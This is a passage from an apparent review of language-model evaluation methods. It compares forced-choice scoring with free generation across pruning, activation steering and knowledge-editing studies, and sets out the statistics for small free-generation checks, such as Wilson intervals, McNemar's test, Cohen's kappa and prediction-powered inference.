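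Arithmetic provides clearer evidence of lost ability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and gave it 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6". They checked only the first token of the answer, so earlier mistakes could not have misled the model. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed certain layers near the middle. In another experiment, they removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on candidate-scoring tests but only 63.4% on generation tasks.

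Part of that contrast comes from chance, because guessing earns some points on multiple-choice tests. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, rechecked 13 published rankings of which tasks suffer most when a model is damaged or its working conditions get harder. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after a correction for chance or a comparison within one format. For the layer-pruning results of Shrestha and colleagues, the gap roughly halved. In another case, longer inputs lowered Mistral 7B's score by 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, which makes the math test look more fragile. After correction for chance, the model had lost 48% of its ability on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU.

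Wang and Bagci then ran their own comparison on eight models, with 16 short-answer tasks in several formats and seven kinds of damage. Their measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, which equals one minus the normalised drop. They modelled it as

share remaining = exp(−*n* × *h*)

The strength of the damage, *h*, is the same for all tasks and formats, and *n* is the fragility of one task in one format. Under compression, *n* was typically 1.4 times as large for writing a short answer as for scoring the candidates. It was 2.1 times as large for writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 6.5 times as large for writing the answer twice with a comma in between. If candidate scoring keeps 80% of its above-chance accuracy, the predicted share for a plain written answer is 0.8^1.4, or 73%. The predicted share is 63% for the JSON answer and 23% for the repeated answer.

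Most of the extra loss in the last two formats comes from broken formatting. At intermediate damage, 83% of the replies marked wrong in the repeated format broke the required form, and most of those still contained the correct answer. A strict grader would make the compression look far more harmful than it was.

The smaller difference between scoring and plain writing is less certain. Wang and Bagci predicted that it would appear in at least seven of the eight models even if they set chance to zero for every written answer, but it appeared in five. Their results also apply only to short answers, since longer tasks such as multi-step reasoning and programming followed different patterns.

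### Steering on two choices

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next. In contrastive activation addition, the vector is the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and activations for answers that show its opposite.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this method for seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Raj used the probability of that answer, after rescaling the two answers' probabilities to sum to 1, as a score for choosing the layer and strength of the steering. The chosen settings worked almost as well on new two-choice questions (an average gain of 0.124) as on the questions used to choose them (0.125).

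Steering changed written answers less reliably. For three of the behaviours, Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts under each steering condition. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which condition the answer came from.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
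| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal reduced refusal, but steering towards it did not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, so a developer who trusted the two-choice result might have increased it while trying to reduce it. Nobody checked the grader against human ratings, and small differences such as that between 1.86 and 2.08 are weak evidence that hallucination actually increased, but it did not fall as expected.

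Some effects were visible only in generated text. Steering away from refusal left Llama 3.1 unable to finish its reply on 7 of the 24 prompts, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded those prompts from the ratings for that model. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, the same model began by declining and then gave several tips for lowering a tax bill. An evaluator who looked only at the start of that reply would have recorded a refusal.

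Raj had also limited the steering to settings that lowered scores by no more than about 3 points on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, all multiple-choice tests. With those settings, accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. GSM8K also tests a different ability, so the difference in format may not be the cause. Still, the limit did not prevent a loss in written problem-solving.

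An earlier comparison found that a steering method that does well on two-choice questions also tends to do well on open-ended answers. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) tested four ways of calculating a steering vector on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The average-difference method was best for all seven behaviours on two-choice questions. For open-ended answers, it was best for four and second-best for three. However, Im and Li calculated new vectors from open-ended examples for the second test, so their results don't show whether a vector tuned on two-choice questions will change written answers.

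Steering also had a much larger effect on two-choice questions than on open-ended answers. On two-choice questions about refusal, the average probability of the refusing answer was 23% with steering in one direction and 88% in the other. In open-ended answers, the same method changed GPT-4's rating of refusal by only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The two tests used different steering strengths, which may explain some of the difference.

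Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used the training examples to calculate how well each layer separates the two sides of a behaviour, then steered only at the three best layers. This typically achieved 97% of the best possible improvement on two-choice questions and 90% to 100% on open-ended ones. They also tried to predict from the activations whether steering had worked on a particular answer. Their predictions were nearly perfect for three of the five behaviours on two-choice questions, but inconsistent on open-ended ones, so researchers may still need to read the replies even when a method finds good settings in both formats.

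### Knowledge editing and teacher forcing

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to a particular question without retraining the whole model. For years, researchers reported success rates close to 100%, largely because of how they tested the edits.

The usual tests relied on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. Write *y* for the correct tokens and *ŷ* for the tokens the model predicts. The two procedures are:

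teacher forcing: *ŷ*ⱼ = most probable token given *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁

free generation: *ŷ*ⱼ = most probable token given *q*, *ŷ*₁ … *ŷ*ⱼ₋₁

Teacher forcing takes a single pass through the model, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. Evaluators then typically calculate the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

One edit in the research literature is meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Suppose the name has four tokens, "Hor", "acio", "Cop" and "pola", and the edited model's most probable first token is "Walter". Teacher forcing records one error, replaces "Walter" with "Hor" and continues. The model can now easily predict "acio", and if it also predicts both surname tokens, the edit scores 75%. In free generation, the model would continue from "Walter" and name the wrong man.

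The gap between teacher-forced accuracy and free-generation accuracy grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time when everything before it is correct. Its average token accuracy under teacher forcing is 90% at any length, but if the errors are independent, it writes a complete ten-token answer correctly 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time.

The test can hide these errors because it gives partial credit. If every token is correct under teacher forcing, greedy decoding must produce exactly the same tokens, so a test that required a complete match would not hide them. Content scoring also feeds the model the earlier tokens of each candidate. This is appropriate for ranking candidates, but a high probability for the later tokens does not mean that the model would have generated them on its own.

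Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, retested six editing methods with ordinary question answering. After editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered on average 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Success also fell sharply on two older editing benchmarks, so the harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

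To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the parts of the test separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. The table arranges their results so that each row keeps the changes above it. FT-M retrains part of the model, ROME and MEMIT alter the parameters linked to a fact, and GRACE and WISE add separate memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, question only | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
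| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Language model grades the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered success by an average of 19 points, and letting the model stop by itself lowered it by another 20. Before that second change, the test had cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model would have written after that point. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then falsely added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the correct name.

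The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the added instructions, FT-M scored 100% both with teacher forcing and when continuing from its own tokens, as it must if every token is correct. When the model also had to stop by itself, only 20.2% of its answers passed. Removing teacher forcing but keeping the cut-off would therefore not have revealed the problem.

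Each edit in these tests started from a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 edits in a row to the same copy, average success in ordinary question answering was only about 10%.

Some researchers have since changed their methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure and notes that edits that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse without it. But *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) says teacher forcing is still widely used in editing research, and that even a correct written answer cannot show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

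## Planning and analysing a small free-generation check

Suppose an evaluator has forced-choice results for 2,000 items. How much a free-generation check can show about these results depends on which items the evaluator picks, how many they pick, and what they calculate from the answers.

### The procedure

A sound check has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the check could overturn, and how large a difference would overturn it.
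2. Draw the items at random from the full forced run, or at random within groups of items.
3. Fix the prompt, the decoding settings and the grader before generating any answers to the sampled items. Try them out on other items.
4. Generate several answers to each item.
5. Read the answers.
6. Compare the written and scored answers item by item, and keep the full table of counts.
7. Report every item that dropped out, and why.

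The claim determines whether to calculate the accuracy gap or the disagreement rate. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as agreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method in which researchers set these limits, called equivalence bounds, in advance. The check then supports the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies within the bounds. If the bounds are 5 points either way and the interval for the gap runs from −2 to 8, the check is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more items.

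Random sampling matters because many benchmark files list their questions by subject, so the first 100 may all be about algebra. Sampling within groups, called stratified sampling, guarantees enough items of a rare kind, but the evaluator then has to weight each group's result by its share of the full run. Suppose the two best candidates had nearly equal scores on 200 of the 2,000 items. The evaluator draws 50 of these and 50 of the other 1,800, and finds 20 disagreements in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw rate is 22%, but the estimate for the full run is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

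Besides validating the grader, reading the answers can show that the model misunderstood the prompt, or that it typically gives a kind of answer that the list of options leaves out.

The evaluator should calculate how much dropped items could change the result. If 5 of 60 items fail for technical reasons and 12 of the other 55 show disagreement, the disagreement rate is 22%. It would have been 20% if the five dropped items had all shown agreement and 28% if they had all shown disagreement.

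### What different sample sizes support

Even a perfect result in a small sample leaves some doubt. If the true disagreement rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* randomly drawn items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 50 items, the bound is 5.8%. Fifty matching answers therefore rule out a 10% disagreement rate fairly well, but not a 5% rate. In a forced run of 2,000 items, a 5% rate would mean 100 answers that differ from those given in free generation.

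The table gives the bound for other sample sizes, along with 95% intervals for samples in which 10% or 30% of the answers differ.

| Items | No disagreement: upper bound | 10% observed | 30% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4% to 21% | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6% to 17% | 22% to 40% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7% to 15% | 24% to 37% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 7% to 13% | 26% to 35% |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. With 50 to 100 items, you can distinguish a serious problem from a minor one, but you need several hundred to measure a rate to within a few percentage points.

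These are Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The more familiar formula, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. If no answers differ, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty. In the paper's simulations of evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

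Another option is the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary. For 12 disagreements in 60 items, the Wilson interval is 12% to 32% and the exact interval is 11% to 32%, so the choice hardly matters. For 5 disagreements in 6 items, the Wilson interval is 44% to 97% and the exact interval is 36% to 99.6%. Both are wide because six items can show that disagreement occurs but give only a very rough estimate of how often.

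### A paired table of 100 items

Suppose a check of 100 items gives these counts:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored answer right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Scored answer wrong** | 5 | 15 |

Candidate scoring got 80 items right and free generation got 65, so the accuracy gap is 15 points. To find its uncertainty, give each item the value +1 if only the scored answer was right, −1 if only the free answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap. With *b* = 20, *c* = 5 and *n* = 100, their variance is

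variance = (*b* + *c*)/*n* − [(*b* − *c*)/*n*]² = 0.25 − 0.0225 = 0.2275

The standard error is √(0.2275/100), or 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 15 ± 9 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula, too, can give intervals that are too narrow for small paired samples. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible split among the four cells as equally likely gives a similar interval of about 5 to 24 points, so the problem is minor here.

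An evaluator with only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples, and the interval would be 15 ± 12. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions. Questions that are hard under one reading are usually hard under the other, and the paired differences cancel this shared difficulty.

McNemar's test assesses whether the gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 25 discordant items, where just one reading was correct. If the two readings were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of 5 or fewer heads in 25 tosses is 0.0020, and doubling it to allow for a gap in the other direction gives *p* = 0.004. A 15-point gap would therefore be very unlikely if the readings were equally accurate.

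The calculation above uses the exact version of the test. The approximate version compares (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), here 225/25 = 9, with a chi-squared distribution and gives *p* = 0.003. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test overly conservative and favour the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives *p* = 0.002 here. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-*p* when there are fewer than 20 discordant items and the approximate version otherwise.

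The test checks only for a gap in accuracy, so discordant items in opposite directions cancel out. If 13 had favoured scoring and 12 had favoured free generation, the *p*-value would be 1. The test also has little power when discordant items are rare. With only five, the exact test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.06, even if all five favour the same method. A high *p*-value is therefore not evidence that the two readings are interchangeable.

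In the table of 100 items, the disagreement rate is between 25% and 40%, because the two readings may give different wrong answers on none, some or all of the 15 items that both got wrong. If each reading's wrong answers were spread independently and evenly across three wrong options, the readings would differ on about 10 of those 15 items, and the disagreement rate would be about 35%.

Miller also gives a formula for planning the sample. For one free answer per item, a discordant share *D* and a true gap δ, the number of items needed to detect the gap 80% of the time at the 5% significance level is approximately

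*n* = 7.85 × (*D* − δ²)/δ²

If 25% of items are discordant (*D* = 0.25), detecting a 15-point gap takes about 80 items, a 10-point gap about 190, and a 5-point gap about 780. If only 10% are discordant, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 310 items. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of *D*.

### Repeated answers and related questions

When a model samples its answers, collecting only one per item mixes disagreement between scoring and free generation with random variation between samples. Suppose the scored choice is B, and the model writes B in 70% of its answers and C in the other 30%. A written answer then differs from the scored choice 30% of the time. Two written answers to the same question differ from each other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the scored choice predicts a written answer better than another written answer does.

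With several answers per item, the evaluator can calculate both figures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar control, which compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ when nothing has changed.

The extra answers also reduce noise, but with diminishing returns. In an example by Miller, the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Once there are about four answers per question, adding questions usually helps more than adding answers.

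When 60 questions are each answered five times, the 300 answers are not independent observations. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error across the 60 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies the same principle to rewordings of a question by resampling whole questions rather than individual rewordings. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

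Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance. In a true-or-false example, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into a certain success and every lower one into a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra answers per question cannot reduce it. The check should use the temperature that users will get.

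Greedy decoding may not be repeatable either. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The differences disappeared when the software computed each answer the same way regardless of how many requests the server was handling.

They also cite a comparison with GPT-4 at a fixed cost, in which varying the order of the options gave slightly better agreement (62.5%) than repeating the same order more often (60.9%). In a free-generation check, varying the order makes sense only if the forced run also varied it. Otherwise, the check would test a different prompt.

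Related questions cause the same problem as repeated answers. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for these groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

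The evaluator can estimate the effect before drawing a sample. If each cluster has *m* questions and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = *n*/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

For 200 questions on 40 passages with a within-passage correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/2.2, or about 91. Drawing one question from each of 200 passages avoids this loss, although passages with many questions then need more weight.

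Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, and Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 as a common minimum. In the small clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, including those with repeated answers to the same item.

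### Cohen's kappa and lopsided answers

A high agreement rate can be misleading if both readings nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is the same as that of Scott's π, (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), but *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, allows each reading its own overall share of every answer. Two invented checks, each with 100 yes-or-no questions, show the difference it can make:

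| | Both "yes" | Only scored "yes" | Only written "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the lopsided check, each reading gives "yes" on 95 of the 100 questions, and the two never both give "no" on the same question. Two unrelated sets of answers with these shares would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the questions, so 90% agreement is no better than chance.

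*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example. Examiners rated eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of 60 (88%). Of these agreements, 52 were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. In a rearranged version of the data, with 27 "yes" agreements and 26 "no" agreements, agreement was still 88% but kappa was 0.77.

Scored answers can still be useful when kappa is near zero. In the lopsided check, they correctly show that the model nearly always writes "yes", but they cannot identify the questions on which it will write "no", which may be the ones that matter in a safety test. In the misgendering study, correlations were also near zero even though raw agreement was fairly high. The evaluator should therefore report the agreement rate, kappa and the full table together.

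On multiple-choice benchmarks, the correct answers are often spread evenly over the letters, so the problem is smaller. With four equally common options, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.87. An evaluator can also calculate kappa for whether each answer was right or wrong. In the paired table of 100 items, observed agreement is 75%, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59%, and kappa is 0.39.

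### Correcting the full forced result

You can also use the check to estimate what free generation would have scored on the full set. The method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines easily obtained predictions for many items with trusted measurements for a few (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Powered Inference*). Here, the forced results are the predictions and the graded free answers are the measurements.

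Suppose the forced accuracy is 75% on all 2,000 items, and the paired table comes from a random sample of 100 of them. Then

corrected estimate = 75% − (80% − 65%) = 60%

The estimate is lower than the 65% observed in the sample because the sample happened to be easy. Candidate scoring got 80% right on the sample but only 75% overall.

Its standard error has two parts, one for the differences in the sample and one for the forced results on the full set:

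standard error = √(0.2275/100 + 0.1875/2,000) = 4.9 points

The 0.1875 is the variance of the forced results, 0.75 × 0.25. The formula assumes two separate sets of items, but an overlap of 100 in 2,000 makes little difference.

The 100 free answers alone give an estimate of 65% with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or 4.8 points. The 2,000 forced results have not made the estimate more precise, because the differences between the readings vary as much from item to item as the free results do, with a variance of 0.2275 in both cases.

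The correction helps much more when the readings rarely differ. Suppose they differ on only 6 of the 100 items, with scoring correct on 5 and free generation correct on 1. If forced accuracy in the sample is still 80%, free accuracy is 76% and the corrected estimate is 71%. The variance of the differences falls to 0.06 − 0.0016 = 0.0584, and the standard error of the corrected estimate falls to 2.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the free answers alone.

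Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with weak predictions by applying only part of the correction. They multiply the difference between the forced accuracy on the full set and in the sample by a weight λ:

tuned estimate = free accuracy in the sample + λ × (forced accuracy overall − forced accuracy in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the forced results, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight depends on how closely the two readings agree on which items are right. For the paired table, the best weight is about 0.48, which gives 65% + 0.48 × (75% − 80%) = 62.6%, with a standard error of 4.4 points.

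*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. When the forced set is much larger than the sample, the tuned method reduces the number of free answers needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the forced and free results. In the paired table, the correlation is 0.42, so the reduction is about 18%. With only 6 discordant items, the correlation is 0.83 and the reduction is about 69%, so 100 free answers are as informative as roughly 300 without the method. An evaluator who kept the probability of each correct answer could use it in place of the forced right-or-wrong result, and might need even fewer free answers if the probability predicts the free results better.

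Tuning adds error in small samples because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few answers. *PPI++* describes the method as essentially never worse than using the sample alone, but this claim relies on large-sample results. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in small samples the method helps only if the correlation between the two results exceeds a certain level. If they are unrelated, the tuned estimate is always worse than the sample alone.

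*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the plain correction is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians introduced in the 1970s, and that the tuned version corresponds to their generalised regression estimator. Survey research therefore already has methods for related problems, such as deciding how many items to draw from each group.

The usual formulas also assume that the evaluator chose the sample independently of the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation makes this assumption, although newer versions allow the choice of items to depend on earlier answers. An evaluator who keeps adding items until the gap looks small needs one of those versions. The correction applies only to the average, so it cannot show which of the other 1,900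 forced results are wrong.

### Two published checks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a check of about the size discussed here in *OVO-S-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,680 questions about spatial relations in videos. They drew 50 items from each of the benchmark's four levels and had GPT-5.4 answer all 200 in its own words, using the same video frames as the multiple-choice run. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer as fully right, partly right or wrong. A second judge agreed with Gemini on whether the answer was fully right for 96% of items.

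GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on multiple choice and 45.0% when it wrote its own answers. Another 20% of the free answers were partly right. One, for example, described pillows as lying side by side in rows but missed their triangular arrangement. Half credit for these answers raises the free score to 55.0%, so the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores partly right answers.

The paper gives totals but no paired table, so readers cannot run McNemar's test directly, but they can work out limits on its result. GPT-5.4 got 111 items right with multiple choice and 90 in its own words, so *b* − *c* = 21. Of the 89 items it got wrong with multiple choice, 37%, or about 33, had a free answer that was at least partly right, so *c* is at most 33 and *b* at most 54. In this least favourable case, the exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, and the 95% interval for the gap is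 10.5 ± 9 points. If *c* were zero, the interval would be 10.5 ± 4 points. The strict gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

The sample was easier than the full benchmark, on which GPT-5.4's multiple-choice score was 4.6 points lower, at 50.9%. A difference of this size is not surprising for 200 items, but it means that 45.0% is probably too high an estimate of free-generation accuracy on the full test. Subtracting the sample's 10.5-point gap between the two formats from 50.9% gives a corrected estimate of 40.4%. The results for single levels are much less certain. The gap was 8 points on each of the two lower levels, 14 on the third and 12 on the fourth, but with only 50 items per level, these differences could easily be chance.

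In the multiple-choice run, GPT-5.4 wrote a letter and a program extracted it, so this check did not test candidate scoring. The gap measures the effect of hiding the options and of grading free text.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller check in *CDEval*, a benchmark of 2,953 two-option questions about cultural values. They gave GPT-4 questions without the options and read its answers. Five-sixths of the answers discussed both sides without preferring either, and the rest took a clear position in line with the benchmark results.

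Didenko and colleagues describe GPT-4's balanced answers as "five out of six" completions. The sample had 60 questions, 10 from each of six cultural dimensions, so this means 50 out of 60. The 95% interval is about 72% to 91%, much narrower than the 36% to 99.6% for five answers to only six questions. Balanced answers were therefore clearly the norm for GPT-4 on these questions.

The forced results don't show this. For example, GPT-4's average score for long-term orientation was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks like a clear preference. Neutral replies were rare when the prompt required a choice, and the researchers counted each as 0.5. As in the OVO-S-Bench check, the forced answers were generated text, so the comparison measures the effect of listing the options and requiring a choice, not of scoring probabilities.

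The CDEval check does not compare the two answers item by item. The paper gives one example of each kind of answer, but it gives no exact counts and does not explain how the readers decided that an answer was balanced. A table with the forced choice and the written position for each of the 60 questions would have shown whether the few clear answers matched the forced ones. But with only about 10 clear answers, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would have been 26% even if they had all matched.

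## What agreement and disagreement say about validity

Suppose that in a free-generation check, a model's written answers differ from its top-scored ones on 30% of the questions. Whether this discredits the forced-choice result depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure. One view is that written text is the behaviour of interest and candidate scores are only a proxy for it. Another is that the probabilities show what a model has learned, while prompting and writing add demands that can hide it. A third is that the two methods may measure different things and suit different uses.

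### Written text as the behaviour of interest

If people see only a model's text, a score that fails to predict that text is of little use to them, even if it is stable and takes little compute. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) shows how far benchmarks had moved from ordinary use. Multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard, but only 7.2% of those in real ChatGPT conversations, as noted earlier.

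This view fits chat models well, including small ones, because a model that ranks the right answer first but cannot write it doesn't help its user.

This view fits base models badly, since text that doesn't answer the question gives the evaluator little information about the model's knowledge or about the chat model that developers will later train from it. The view also fails for software that ranks fixed options. *Agree to Disagree?* points out that people use language models to rank existing texts as well as to generate new ones. A speech-recognition program, for example, may use a model to choose among several possible transcripts. In that case the evaluator wants to measure the ranking itself, and free text would be the proxy.

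Even for a chat model, a written test answer is only a sample of behaviour under the evaluator's prompt. It can misrepresent real use if users ask different questions or ask the same ones differently.

### Probabilities as evidence of knowledge

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest a similar distinction for language models. To test whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after those words, or quote the words in a prompt and ask which word should come next. With the prompt, the model has to interpret the question and report on the quoted text, as well as know the grammar.

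Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurements with prompting on six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families. The direct measurements were nearly always the most accurate. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. A failure under prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. These models are now old, and the study used only three types of prompt, none with solved examples.

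The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. A person can correct a slip when given more time, but a model always computes the same distribution from the same text, so Katzir attributes its errors to its competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to plain sentences, and its performance in its responses to prompts. They also note that solved examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. This weakens Katzir's argument, but it also weakens their own, because if a model can find an answer only by reasoning, its immediate probabilities understate what it can do.

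Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra task demands harm less capable models more, as they do with younger children. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, number puzzles and trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The models either wrote an answer or had a fixed set of answers scored.

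Scoring generally had a smaller advantage over writing in larger models, except in the Pythia family. This trend was statistically significant only for the number puzzles. In a test of one model at ten stages of training, accuracy on these puzzles rose earlier with scoring than with writing.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model has learned 10% of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest. It scores 55% on forced choice and 10% when it has to write the answer. A model that has learned 80% scores 90% and 80%. The gap falls from 45 points to 10, and it also falls on the log-odds scale that Hu and Frank used, even though writing the answers is no harder for the weaker model. But guessing cannot explain why the gap also shrank when Hu and Frank compared direct probabilities with prompts on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because chance was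 50% under both methods.

The trick questions also show that scoring can overstate a model's ability. The smaller models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the intuitive one, but they assigned much more to other answers than to either. Their success in the forced choice is therefore poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

Results for instruction-tuned models are mixed. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models in base and instruction-tuned versions. Sentence probabilities distinguished plausible from implausible sentences well in every model, but when prompted, Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt, and Mistral did not. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

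| Method | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentence probabilities | **82%** | 73% |
| Asking which sentence is more plausible | 63% | **84%** |

Instruction tuning made the probabilities less accurate and the prompted answers more accurate. Other prompts did much worse on the same tuned model, so the 84% depends on finding the right prompt.

This research gives ordinary forced-choice benchmarks less support than it may seem to. The researchers scored most of the "prompted" answers too, by comparing the probabilities of replies such as "1" and "2". Label scoring on MMLU works the same way, so their distrust of prompting applies to it as well. Their evidence favours scoring plain sentences, and they compared scoring with freely written answers only on the number puzzles and trick questions.

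### Different measures for different uses

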